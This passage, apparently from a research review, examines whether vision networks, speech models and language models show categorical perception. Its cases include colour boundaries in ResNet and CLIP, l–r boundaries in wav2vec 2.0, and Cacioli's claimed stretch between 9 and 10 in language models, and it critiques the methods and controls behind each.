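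A simple readout with no network illustrates the worry about colour space. Computers store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, which can be plotted as a point in a cube. The hues in the main experiment run along six edges of this cube, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta and back to red, with 60 degrees of hue to each edge. The readout gives every colour the name of the nearest training colour in the cube, and the training colours are 60 degrees apart. If two of them are red and yellow, the boundary between them is halfway, at orange. Shifting all the training colours by 15 degrees moves the boundary by only 10, and shifting them another 15 in the same direction moves it by a further 20. Half of all possible positions of the training colours put the boundary in the middle third of an edge. The boundaries therefore cluster around the middles of the six edges, even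 without a network. One of these clusters is between cyan and blue, where de Vries and colleagues found a strong boundary in every type of network they tried.

The cube can't explain all the results. It predicts six evenly spaced clusters of boundaries, with one between red and yellow, but ResNet-18 had two there. The researchers repeated the experiment with hues on a circle inside the cube, which removes the effect of the corners. The boundaries became noisier but returned to their earlier places when the images also included grey words and backgrounds of varying brightness.

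The reviewers asked for a test of an untrained network. With random weights, the boundaries were noisy and jumped as the bands moved, but de Vries and colleagues saw a general tendency towards stable boundaries and wrote that forming categories may be inherent in the network's structure. They showed this as a picture of the readouts' answers but gave no overlap score to compare with the trained network's 74 per cent, so it is unclear how much of the stability came from training.

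They also trained a network on images whose hues they had shifted at random, by a different amount for each image. The clear boundaries disappeared, so the colours in the training images must matter. But random shifts both break the link between colours and objects and make all hues about equally common. We therefore cannot tell from this control whether the original network had learned which colours are useful for recognising objects or merely which colours are common.

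There is some evidence that common colours help shape the network's colour categories. The researchers grouped the vivid pixels from about 535,000 ImageNet pictures into seven clusters by hue alone, and many of the edges between clusters, though not all, fell near the network's boundaries. They also found much the same categories with readouts attached to the network's first stage, where units respond to small patches and are far from recognising objects. Training adjusts the early weights to help the object task, so the categories may still arise because they are useful for that task, but the result fits at least as well with the first stage adapting to the colours it receives.

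By contrast, a ResNet-18 trained only to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, also on ImageNet pictures, had a very different arrangement of colours in its final layer. The training task evidently affects what the final layer retains. It is slightly unclear how general the object result is. Deeper versions of ResNet and four other designs gave broadly similar boundaries, sometimes with one more or one fewer, but VGG19, a close relative of the VGG16 network described earlier, did not.

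### Colour categories with and without text

CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions, so its training data includes colour words. In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) compared CLIP with object classifiers by training a readout on a task without colour categories. The readout received four pictures of the same shape, three in one random colour and one in another, and had to pick the odd one out.

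The test had no right answer. Each trial used two pictures in the test colour, one in a typical colour from one category, such as blue, and one in a typical colour from another, such as green. If the readout picked the green picture as the odd one out, the test colour counted as blue for that trial. Akbarinia repeated this with 2,904 shapes and all 28 pairs of eight colour categories, then compared each test colour's winning category with the names people had given to 209 standard colour chips.

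| How the category was chosen | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Nearest typical colour in the red-green-blue cube | 68% |
| Object classifiers, best layer | 76% |
| Best of 24 networks trained on other visual tasks | 82% |
| CLIP, image layers only | 89% |
| CLIP, choosing among written colour names | 95% |

Akbarinia concludes that vision networks explain about 80 per cent of the human data and that language accounts for the rest. The first row complicates that conclusion, because assigning each colour to the nearest typical example in the cube already agrees with people on 68 per cent of the chips, without any learning or warping. The best object classifier agrees with people on about 17 more of the 209 chips, and the ImageNet-trained ResNet50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet-18, does no better than this baseline. Akbarinia replies that when he counts only confident answers, agreement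 in the cube falls to a third of its value, while the networks' agreement hardly changes. This favours the networks, although it depends on how one converts distance into confidence.

The difference between CLIP and the object classifiers may not come from language either, because CLIP was also trained on different images. One network trained without text reached 82 per cent, which narrows the gap with CLIP's image layers from 13 percentage points to 7. But it was the best of 24 networks, so some of its lead could be luck.

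Those 24 networks are the most useful part of the work for explaining the categories, because they differ only in the task they were trained on. They come from Taskonomy, a collection of networks with the same 50-layer encoder, trained on the same four million or so pictures, mostly of indoor scenes. Networks trained on tasks about meaning, such as recognising objects or dividing a picture into its parts, agreed best with people. Those trained on three-dimensional tasks, such as estimating depth, came next. Networks trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as finding edges, removing noise or reproducing the picture, all did worse than the colour cube, and the worst reached only 16 per cent.

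Since all 24 networks received the same colours, the statistics of the images cannot by themselves explain why some developed human-like categories. Object labels that go along with colours cannot be necessary either, given the results for depth, because a depth estimator learns no names. A very low score, near 16 per cent, could mean that a layer lacks colour categories or that this readout cannot decode its colours. The colour cube is the network's input, so a readout that does worse than the cube may have failed because colour information was lost or awkwardly arranged.

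In the object classifiers and CLIP, agreement with people was never highest in the final layer. In the Taskonomy networks, it usually peaked fairly early and then fell. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, however, found that the structure of categories a network was trained to name grew towards the output. This difference makes sense if late layers arrange their inputs by the trained categories and drop distinctions that don't help with those. Akbarinia lists scene classification among the tasks that produce human-like colour categories, whereas de Vries and colleagues found a very different arrangement in their scene classifier. The choice of layer may explain this conflict, since Akbarinia ranked networks by their best layer and de Vries and colleagues reported the last one.

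The two studies' results also differ for the early layers of the network, where Akbarinia found no category effect. He measured agreement with human colour names, while the other researchers looked for stable boundaries. An early layer could have stable boundaries where people have none.

Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, found something like this without training a readout. They showed 21 networks patches that differed only in hue and compared the activity patterns in every layer, using a version of cosine similarity that corrects for the stimuli. They used the results to estimate how easily each layer could distinguish one hue from another. In the first layer, networks with and without language training had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow, which are not the colour categories of ordinary speech. Gokan and Shapiro attribute these categories to efficient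 coding of the input. Networks with shortcut connections between layers, such as ResNets, had systematically different categories.

They report that language strengthened minor colour distinctions that networks trained only on images already had, rather than creating new categories, and that it made different networks agree more. This account of language is more cautious than Akbarinia's, and the measurement behind it is closer to discrimination. However, the source is a conference abstract and does not give effect sizes.

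Work on newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, has concentrated on naming. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested five such models on 957 colour samples. They named typical colours accurately but did much worse on others, and changing a model's language component while keeping its visual component the same changed the names it gave. A boundary in a model's answers may therefore come from its language component, even if the model encodes the colours evenly. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP's deepest layers have many units that respond to written text and fewer that link colours with their names. One possible problem is that writing in an image could affect how CLIP responds to the colours, but Akbarinia's coloured shapes contain no writing.

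These comparisons also depend on which human categories are used. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) points out that Akbarinia scores networks against a few separate labels, whereas human colour categories shade into one another and differ in size. The labels also vary between languages. In *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*, Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues (2025) studied the Himba, whose language used to have one term for blue and green but now has separate ones, and still has none for purples. A network that categorises purples as English speakers do would therefore not match Himba speakers.

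### Facial expressions in networks trained on identity

Padgett and Cottrell trained their 1998 network to name the expressions they later tested it on, whereas networks trained on identity have not learned those names. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that networks trained to name people still come to represent facial expressions, and that networks trained to name expressions come to represent identity. It suggests that the two tasks complement each other, so a system can handle both more efficiently together.

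Information that a network's task doesn't require can survive because nothing removes it, and a readout can recover expressions from a layer even if the layer doesn't stretch the boundary between them. Identity labels can also carry information about expression. If one actor smiles in most of his photographs and another scowls, a network can use the expression to help name the person, and F_cat along a morph from a smile to a scowl is then no longer zero.

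Zhou and colleagues (*Science Advances*, 2022) came closer to testing categorical perception. They presented morphed facial expressions to a network trained on face identity, a network of the same design trained on objects, and an untrained one. All three had units that responded selectively to expressions, but only those in the face-trained network reliably resembled human observers in showing a category effect along the morphs and in which expressions they confused.

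The comparison used the same morphs for all three networks and included an untrained control, so neither uneven steps between morphs nor the network's design is likely to have caused the difference. It is still unclear which part of the face training mattered. The face-trained network differed from the object-trained one in both its pictures and its labels, and a network that has processed huge numbers of faces may learn the usual ways in which faces vary with or without labels. Training another network on the same photographs without labels, or with labels for something like the direction of the light, would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the labels. Labels also entered the analysis in another way, because the researchers used expression labels to choose which units to examine.

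### Speech sounds without phoneme labels

Earlier work on phoneme boundaries in speech recognisers used networks that had learned phoneme labels. In 2019, Ni, Hasegawa-Johnson and Scharenborg retrained such a network on ambiguous sounds between l and r, much as a listener adapts to a speaker with an unusual accent. The network's classification of these sounds changed after only a few examples, and more examples had little further effect. The experiment used identification to measure how fast a labelled boundary moves.

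Self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 learn from recordings without transcripts. Wav2vec 2.0 turns the sound wave into a series of short frames, hides some of them, and learns to predict the hidden frames from the others. Engineers can then train it further, or fine-tune it, to transcribe speech. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, tested versions of this model on 11-step continua from "lih" to "rih".

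They wanted to know whether the model uses the rules of English about which sounds can follow each other. English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr", and people who hear an ambiguous sound after t tend to hear an r, while after s they tend to hear an l. The researchers put the same l–r sounds after a t, an s or a v. They measured how close the activity pattern for each sound X was to the patterns for the two ends of its continuum:

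similarity to R = 1 − D(X, R) / [D(X, R) + D(X, L)],

where D is the cosine distance.

In the fine-tuned model, the output and the activity patterns switched from l to r once, near the middle of the continuum. The switch came at step 4 after t and at step 6 after s. The effect of the preceding consonant emerged around the fourth of the model's 12 later layers. The effect was weaker in the model that had never received transcripts, and absent in a model with random weights and in one trained the same way on 600 hours of everyday noises instead of speech.

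The l–r sounds are identical in the two contexts, so uneven steps along the continuum cannot produce the shift. Neither the network's design nor self-supervised training on sound in general is enough to produce it, but learning from English speech evidently is, even without phoneme labels. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema caution that their exploratory results, from a few sound combinations, don't establish how common the effect is in such models.

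However, a shifting boundary is evidence about identification. The similarity score cannot show whether the model stretches the space between l and r, because the score produces an S-shaped curve even when nothing is stretched. Suppose the patterns for the two end sounds are at right angles, and the patterns for the sounds in between rotate from one to the other in ten equal steps of 9 degrees. The similarity to R rises by 0.18 in the step just after the middle but by only 0.014 in the last step. Measuring the distance between the patterns for neighbouring sounds would test for stretching, and the same recordings could be used.

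The researchers also trained separate readouts to tell l from r in real words. These were 90 to 99 per cent accurate for the models trained on sound, including the one trained on everyday noises, and 62 to 71 per cent accurate for the untrained models. So a model without any experience of speech can represent l and r well enough for a readout to separate them. But it does not show the effect of context, which is better evidence that a model has learned about English.

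In 2022, Millet and Dunbar compared speech models with French and English speakers' judgements on ABX discrimination trials. They tested wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT (a related model that predicts which group of similar sounds each hidden frame belongs to) and an older type of self-supervised model. If learning a language's categories warps a model's representation, a model trained on French should predict French listeners' judgements better than one trained on English does, and vice versa. They found a small effect of this kind in the older model. The representations in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT seemed much the same whichever language the models were trained on.

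This makes it less likely that a stretch at a phoneme boundary in these two models would be specific to one language. The later work on l and r does not directly contradict this, because it tested how neighbouring sounds change the interpretation of an ambiguous one and did not compare languages. A model could encode single sounds in much the same way whether it learned French or English, and still learn which sound sequences its language allows.

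### Which explanations can the studies separate?

Much of this research measures where a category ends, and less of it measures whether stimuli near the end are easier to tell apart.

| Work | What it measured | Comparison that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues | Position of a readout's colour boundaries, and how fast it learns to group colours | Same network, different training hues |
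| Akbarinia | Identification, by grouping with typical colours | Same images, 24 different tasks |
| Gokan and Shapiro | Similarity between the activity patterns for different hues | Training with and without language |
| *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* | Identification, by naming | Same visual part, different language part |
| de Heer Kloots and Zuidema | Identification, and similarity to the ends of a continuum | Speech, everyday noise and random weights |
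| Millet and Dunbar | Discrimination, compared with human ABX judgements | French and English |

The trained readout is the easiest explanation to rule out, because researchers can compare activity patterns directly. Gokan and Shapiro did this for colour and still found categories, so a trained readout cannot fully explain them. It is harder to tell whether their category boundaries match those of de Vries and colleagues, because the two studies used different sets of hues. Measuring the distances between neighbouring hues in the original ResNet-18, with the random-weight network as a baseline, would provide the more direct evidence that the reviewer requested.

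Correlated labels probably contribute in object classifiers, but the depth estimators and the self-supervised speech model show that human-like category boundaries can form without such labels. The Taskonomy networks also give the best evidence that the task matters beyond the statistics of the images, but they don't show why. A depth estimator may need colour to separate an object from its background, as Akbarinia suggests, or it may only preserve colour in a form his readout can use.

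Two changes to the training images would help show where a network's colour boundaries come from. The first is to rotate every hue in ImageNet by 30 degrees and train a new network with the same labels, which is a version of moving the category boundary. Boundaries learned from the images should rotate by 30 degrees too, while boundaries that come from the edges of the colour cube should stay where they are. The second is to recolour each picture with the hues of another picture chosen at random. Unlike the random shifts that de Vries and colleagues used, this keeps common hues common and breaks only the link between hue and object. If the boundaries remain, they reflect the frequency of the colours, but if they disappear, their usefulness for recognising objects is the better explanation.

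For speech, it is harder to separate how common a sound is from how useful it is, because training a model to predict hidden frames favours learning whatever is common. But efficient coding predicts that a model will resolve the rare sounds between l and r poorly. If the steps from l to r are acoustically equal, a peak in the distance between the model's representations of neighbouring steps near the boundary would therefore be evidence against efficient coding. The evidence would be stronger if a model trained on Japanese, which has no such boundary, showed no peak.

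## Language models and the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens can be words, parts of words or single characters, and a separate program called the tokeniser divides the text into them. Nobody teaches the model to call 9 a one-digit number and 10 a two-digit number, but it constantly sees both during training, written at different lengths. Cacioli asked whether models place extra distance between 9 and 10, and concluded in a 2026 preprint that they do, because of the numbers' format rather than knowledge of the categories. The evidence is good for the extra distance but much weaker for its cause.

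### The test and its main results

Cacioli registered the hypotheses and analyses publicly before collecting data. The six models had 3.8 to 9.2 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Five had been trained to follow instructions, and the sixth was the base version of Llama 3. Cacioli gave each model the numbers from 4 to 20 in short sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", averaged the activity for each number over four sentences, and measured the cosine distance between every pair of numbers in each layer.

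Adding 1 to the predicted distance between numbers on opposite sides of 10 gave a higher rank correlation with the measured distances than predictions based on logarithms alone. This held in every layer that Cacioli had designated as primary, which numbered 15 to 23 per model. The result was the same with Euclidean distance and in a second test, which used thirteen numbers from 70 to 130 and a boundary at 100. For the first test, a regression measured how much of the variation in distance the boundary at 10 explained beyond the logarithms.

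| Model | Extra token from 9 to 10? | Average gain in correlation at 10 | Average gain at 100 | Variance the boundary adds at 10 | Names the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | No | 0.023 | 0.319 | 5.0% | No |
| Llama 3 8B, base | No | 0.032 | 0.305 | 6.7% | Not testable |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 0.060 | 0.268 | 14.5% | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 0.063 | 0.279 | 17.4% | Yes, at 10 |
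| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.035 | 0.162 | 7.9% | Yes, at 11–12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Yes | 0.087 | 0.476 | 26.7% | No |

### How large is the stretch?

The gain in correlation doesn't measure the size of the stretch, because the bonus of 1 ranks every crossing pair above every other pair. A layer that added either 0.71 or 71 to the logarithmic distance of every crossing pair would match the table with the bonus perfectly.

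A negative gain is also hard to interpret, because it can occur even when there is a moderate stretch at the boundary. As a control, Cacioli tested a false boundary at 15, using the numbers from 11 to 19, and the table with the bonus did worse in all six models. If a layer followed the logarithms exactly, adding the bonus at 15 would lower the correlation by 0.044. If the layer otherwise followed the logarithms but made the step from 14 to 15 1.5 times its normal length, the bonus would still lower the correlation, by 0.014. The gain becomes positive only when the step is nearly twice its normal length.

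Cacioli also measured the steps directly. The Euclidean distance from 9 to 10, divided by the average distance between other neighbouring numbers, ranged from 1.42 in Phi to 2.29 in Mistral. At 15, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07. Logarithmic spacing alone would give a ratio of about 1.05 at 10, so it can't explain the longer step there. These ratios are the best evidence in the study that the models stretch the boundary.

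Cacioli reports that the effect was 3.9 to 12.7 times as large at 100 as at 10, but this ratio compares gains in correlation. In the instruction-trained Llama, the logarithms alone reached a correlation of 0.92 in the best layer for the numbers from 4 to 20, which left little room for improvement, but only 0.44 for the numbers from 70 to 130. The largest number in the second range is less than twice the smallest, so size matters less and other properties of the numbers matter more. The gap at 100 may well be larger, but these figures don't show how much larger. In Mistral, even the table with the bonus never correlated above 0.32 with the distances around 100, so something else must explain most of how those numbers are arranged.

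A further control, at 150, gave small positive gains of 0.012 to 0.042, although every number in it had three digits. Cacioli suggests that the effect of the boundary at 100 may have extended into this range. Whatever the cause, these gains overlap in size with the gains at 10 in the two Llama models and Qwen, so for those models the step ratios and the control at 15 are more convincing evidence than the gain at 10.

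### The case for format

Cacioli distinguishes "structural" warping, which comes from the input's format, from acquired warping, and gives three reasons for calling this case primarily structural.

The first is a comparison with temperature. The models processed 18 temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, which people might divide into cold and hot at around 22 °C. The tokeniser treats 21 and 23 alike, so the category boundary in the language does not coincide with a break in the format. The table with the bonus did worse in all six models, by 0.009 to 0.069, and Cacioli concludes that category knowledge is not enough to warp the representation.

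These scores can't rule out a moderate stretch, for the same reason as at 15, and there are no step ratios here to show whether one exists. The temperatures also include minus signs and numbers of one, two and three digits. If format affects the distances, these differences would make the division between hot and cold harder to detect, because they don't match it. Logarithms are undefined for temperatures of zero and below, so the continuous prediction must have used some other scale, which Cacioli does not specify. Cacioli acknowledges that there is no definite temperature at which cold becomes hot. A sharper boundary, such as the freezing point of water, would be a better test, provided that all the numbers had the same format.

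Cacioli says that scores at a false boundary of 43 °C were as negative as those at the hot–cold boundary. This was true in Llama, but in four models the score at the hot–cold boundary was less negative, most clearly in Qwen (−0.009 against −0.063). The two tests covered different temperature ranges, so this difference isn't evidence of warping, but it makes the result less clear than Cacioli suggests.

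The second reason comes from a test with seventeen invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", which stood for the positions of the numbers from 4 to 20. When the models were not told the order of the words, adding a boundary bonus gave no consistent gain. When a preamble listed the words in order, the gain was small, from 0.004 to 0.017. Cacioli says the effect with real numbers is 3 to 10 times as large, but the reported averages give factors from about 1.9 in the instruction-trained Llama to about 16 in Gemma.

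Those factors may mean little, because the continuous prediction for the words was the difference between their positions in the list. If the bonus was still 1, as in the general method, it was only as large as one ordinary step. For the real numbers, the bonus was almost ten times the logarithmic step from 9 to 10. The two tests therefore tested the models against stretches of very different sizes, so a smaller gain for the words doesn't necessarily mean a smaller stretch. Step ratios for the invented words would allow a fair comparison.

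The third reason is that the base Llama had about the same stretch as the instruction-trained one, with step ratios of 1.71 and 1.57, so learning to follow instructions didn't create it. The comparison can't rule out learning from text, because the base model had already been trained to predict text and none of the six models had random weights. Cacioli accepts that the models acquire the structure from the statistics of digit strings during this earlier training.

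### Why Llama's stretch must be learned

Llama's tokeniser provides the strongest evidence against a purely structural explanation. It represents 9 and 10 as single tokens (IDs 24 and 605), and the model never receives the characters inside a token. Each token's vector is random before training, so the vector for 9 starts no closer to the vector for 8 than to the vector for 10, and the input has no break between 9 and 10.

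Cacioli concludes from the Llama results that a change in the number of characters is enough to produce the stretch. But Llama can learn that 10 has two characters only from the texts in which the token appears, whether directly or indirectly, so its stretch must be a product of training.

Other language models also learn how their number tokens are spelled. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, a range in which each number is a single token. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and edit distance, which is the fewest characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61 per cent of the variation on average, and the two together about 73 per cent. Telling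 the models to treat the numbers as strings of characters strengthened the effect of spelling, and telling them to treat them as integers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Edit distance could also explain much of the effect Cacioli found at the boundary. Among the numbers from 4 to 20, 60 of the 66 pairs that cross the boundary are two edits apart, while 61 of the 70 pairs that don't cross it are only one edit apart. The control at 15 doesn't separate the two explanations, because any two numbers from 11 to 19 are one edit apart. Pairs that break the pattern would separate them, such as 4 and 14, which cross the boundary with one edit, or 13 and 20, which are two edits apart but don't cross it. Adding edit distance to the regression would show how much of the effect the number of digits still explains.

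The other four tokenisers leave more room for a structural explanation. Gemma and Qwen receive 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, and Mistral and Phi receive the same two tokens after an extra one for the space. In these models, even random weights could produce some gap at 10, because every number from 10 to 19 has a 1 just before its last digit, and a layer that mixes information from neighbouring tokens would make those numbers somewhat alike. Cacioli suggests that an extra token amplifies the effect, since the two Llama models had the smallest gains at 10. However, relative to their other steps, both Llama models had a longer step from 9 to 10 than Phi did. Their gains at 100 were also larger than those of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, even though Llama's tokeniser still adds no token there.

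The effect's location in the network also fits poorly with a break in the input. Cacioli proposes that the gap starts when the model first converts tokens into activity, and that later layers preserve and amplify it. But adding the boundary produced no gain in the early layers of any model. The test detects only large gaps, so it could have missed a small early one, but there is no direct evidence that the gap begins at the input.

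"Structural" and "acquired" don't work well as alternatives for number boundaries, because a model can learn the format in which numbers are written. Llama seems to have learned something about this format, or about a difference in use that goes along with it, and it could have done so without learning the categories "one-digit" and "two-digit". The stretch at the boundary is therefore learned, but it may not be acquired warping in the strict sense, which requires that learning the categories caused it.

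Three simple tests would help narrow down the cause of the gap between 9 and 10. Running the same models with random weights would show how much of the gap comes from the tokenisers. Writing the numbers as 04 to 20 would give them all two digits, and writing them as words would remove the digits. If the gap remained after each of these two changes, the digits in the input could not be causing it.

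Ten is also a round number, and people write round numbers unusually often. Efficient coding predicts finer resolution around common stimuli, so it could lengthen the step from 10 to 11 as well as the step from 9 to 10. The control at 15 can't rule out roundness or a new first digit as explanations, because 15 is a less prominent round number and has the same first digit as its neighbors. The step from 19 to 20 would be another useful control, because it leads to a round number and changes the first digit without changing the number of digits. People's reaction times in comparing two-digit numbers also jump at such decade boundaries, according to research that Cacioli cites.

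### Naming and comparing the numbers

Cacioli tested identification by asking the five instruction-trained models to choose between labels such as "one digit" and "two digits", and reversed the order of the options on half the trials. Gemma switched abruptly at 10, and Qwen switched at 11 or 12. Llama's answers changed gradually without crossing 50 per cent, and Phi's stayed flat. Mistral nearly always chose an option by its position. Cacioli takes this as evidence that a model can have a warped representation even if it cannot identify the categories.

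That inference assumes that a model has not learned the categories if it fails to choose the right label. Gemma's boundary moved by more than two numbers when the wording changed, and only Qwen was consistent across all three wordings. Mistral's results give a clearer reason for doubt. It compared numbers almost perfectly in the boundary study, but *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a control in which it scored exactly 50 per cent when asked which of two numerals was larger. A model whose apparent ability to compare numbers depends on the instructions may also have learned more about digit counts than its choice of label suggests.

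In the discrimination test, the models had to pick the larger of two numbers. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen were right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, while Phi and the base model were at chance. These four capable models made too few errors to test whether accuracy peaked at the boundary. Four registered hypotheses could not be evaluated, three because accuracy was at its ceiling and one because most models had no clear identification boundary.

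Cacioli therefore compared the models' confidence, defined as the difference between a model's pre-softmax scores for the two possible answers. Among pairs with similar logarithmic differences, every model except Phi had higher confidence on those that crossed the boundary. In the four capable models, the increase was between about 1 and 8 per cent. This is some evidence that the number of digits affects the models' answers, but it doesn't show that the stretch is responsible. A two-digit number is always larger than a one-digit number, so a model can answer a pair that crosses the boundary from the number of digits alone, much as a human listener can compare labels instead of sounds.

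The difference in confidence was also absent for the closest pairs, whose logarithms differ by 0.10 to 0.20. These include 9 and 10, where categorical perception should have the largest effect. If the boundary adds a fixed distance and confidence increases with distance, the increase should appear for close pairs too. A harder task that produced errors, such as comparing a numeral with a number word, would allow a proper test of discrimination.

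### Changing the activity inside Llama

Cacioli intervened only on the instruction-trained Llama, adding activity along the direction that best separated one-digit from two-digit numbers. In layer 5, the strongest addition raised confidence by 0.62, or about 8 per cent. In layer 8, it lowered confidence by 0.24. The effect was 0.02 in layer 16, 0.06 in layer 23 and 0.01 in layer 27. Additions of the same strength in random directions had much smaller effects in every layer.

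The comparison with random directions is good evidence that the category direction matters to the answer. Cacioli also calls the later layers, where the boundary was clearest, "causally inert", but the method probably pushed less hard in those layers because it set the strength of each push by the length of a linear decoder's weight vector. A decoder trained to separate the categories needs smaller weights when they are further apart. To raise its output from 0 to 1, it needs a weight vector of length about 0.5 if the gap between the categories is 2, but only 0.1 if the gap is 10. A push of that length would cover a quarter of the first gap and a hundredth of the second.

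A layer with well-separated categories could therefore seem unimportant only because the push was too weak. Moving the activity by the same fraction of the gap in every layer would make the comparison between layers fairer. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with random pushes, which had the same strength as the category push within each layer. The category direction had 70 times the effect of random directions in layer 5 and still had 11 to 34 times the effect in the later layers, so those layers don't look inert by this measure.

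Cacioli's companion study found a similar decline with depth when it changed activity along a direction for number size. It used the same general method and acknowledges two further limits. A decoder with thousands of weights fitted to only 26 numbers does not determine a unique direction, and a model might use the information in a later layer in ways that changing activity along one direction can't reveal.

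### Does the theory of optimal classification apply?

Cacioli says that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory predicts the stretch, and cites them as showing that such warping appears regardless of a network's output behaviour. But their theory covers only networks that learn to name categories, and it assumes that the categories overlap. One-digit and two-digit numbers don't overlap, because 9 always has one digit and 10 always has two.

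Cacioli also compared the fixed bonus with a version that multiplied the distance between pairs that cross the boundary. The fixed bonus fitted better at most primary layers in five of the six models, which Cacioli links to the predicted peak in Fisher information. A narrow stretch would add nearly the same amount to every distance across it. If the numbers lie along a line and the step from 9 to 10 grows by 0.1, the distance from 4 to 20 also grows by 0.1. But a fixed offset between two kinds of input would have the same effect, so the result is consistent with the theory but doesn't favour it over the structural explanation.

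Next-token prediction offers a more promising way to connect the theory with language models. A language model is a classifier in the sense that it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it is trained with the same cross-entropy penalty as an image classifier. Many different tokens can follow the same number, so these categories overlap. The theory would then suggest that the distance between the model's representations of neighboring numbers is stretched wherever the likely next tokens change quickly between those numbers.

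The change from 9 to 10 could be such a place. For a model that reads one digit at a time, a 9 could be the whole number or the start of 95, so another digit is a plausible next token. After 10, another digit is probably less likely. This explanation wouldn't work for Llama, which receives numbers such as 99 as single tokens, but the words that follow one-digit and two-digit numbers might differ in other ways. A researcher could measure how much each model's next-token probabilities change between neighbouring numbers and check whether the largest changes coincide with the longest steps in its hidden layers. The probabilities would be only the model's own estimates, but this would test the theory on the task the model learned.

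### Categories of words, and boundaries between predictions

Cacioli places the study alongside two others on categories in language models, neither of which tests a boundary effect. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues studied concepts such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. They found that models represent a simple set of alternatives as the corners of a simplex, a shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron. They also found that directions for related levels of a hierarchy, such as animal and mammal, are at right angles in a sense the paper defines mathematically. They later tested these results on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts.

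Their method uses separate words, so it has no intermediate cases between a mammal and a bird and no equal steps to compare. As *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out, they also studied the weights that convert a model's final activity into scores for the next token, and considered only single-token concepts.

The shapes may also be less informative than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same right angles and shapes occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. This is plausible partly because any four points in a space of thousands of dimensions form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane.

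*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. Groups formed from the models' activity matched human categories well above chance. But the models did poorly at capturing which members people consider typical, such as a robin rather than a penguin. For most models, the correlation with human typicality ratings was below 0.2. Cacioli summarizes the paper as showing that the models compress categories along typicality gradients much as people do, which is nearly the opposite of this finding.

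Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress categories more aggressively than people do. They measured compression by the number and size of the groups and the spread of their members. Like the clustering scores for image classifiers, this measure can detect compact categories but not stretched distances at their boundaries.

Another line of work does test for boundaries in language models, and it includes the untrained control that Cacioli's study lacks. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the activity after a model's first layer for each of two prompts, then moved from one pattern of activity to the other in equal steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the activity after the last layer had moved. For unrelated prompts, this final activity typically changed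 little at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then changed little again. In models with random weights, it changed almost evenly. The jump became sharper as training progressed, and was sharper in larger models.

Here the input steps are equal by design and the network is the same before and after training, so learning must have produced the jump. The boundary lies between two next-token predictions, so the result resembles the image classifiers' stretch between two labels. It also has similar limits, because the activity patterns between the two prompts may never occur naturally and the measurement comes from just before the output, where abrupt changes are hardest to avoid. Janiak and colleagues also found an exception in Gemma, one of the two models that could name Cacioli's boundary.

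The developers of OLMo, a family of language models, have released copies saved throughout training. Shani and colleagues used 57 copies of one OLMo model and found that its agreement with human categories rose from near zero early in training. Researchers could use the same copies, together with a version with random weights, to test directly where the gap between 9 and 10 comes from, without training a new model. If the tokeniser causes the gap, it should be there before training begins. If the gap is learned, it should grow as training continues, and researchers could check whether it appears before or after the model can predict what follows numbers of different lengths.
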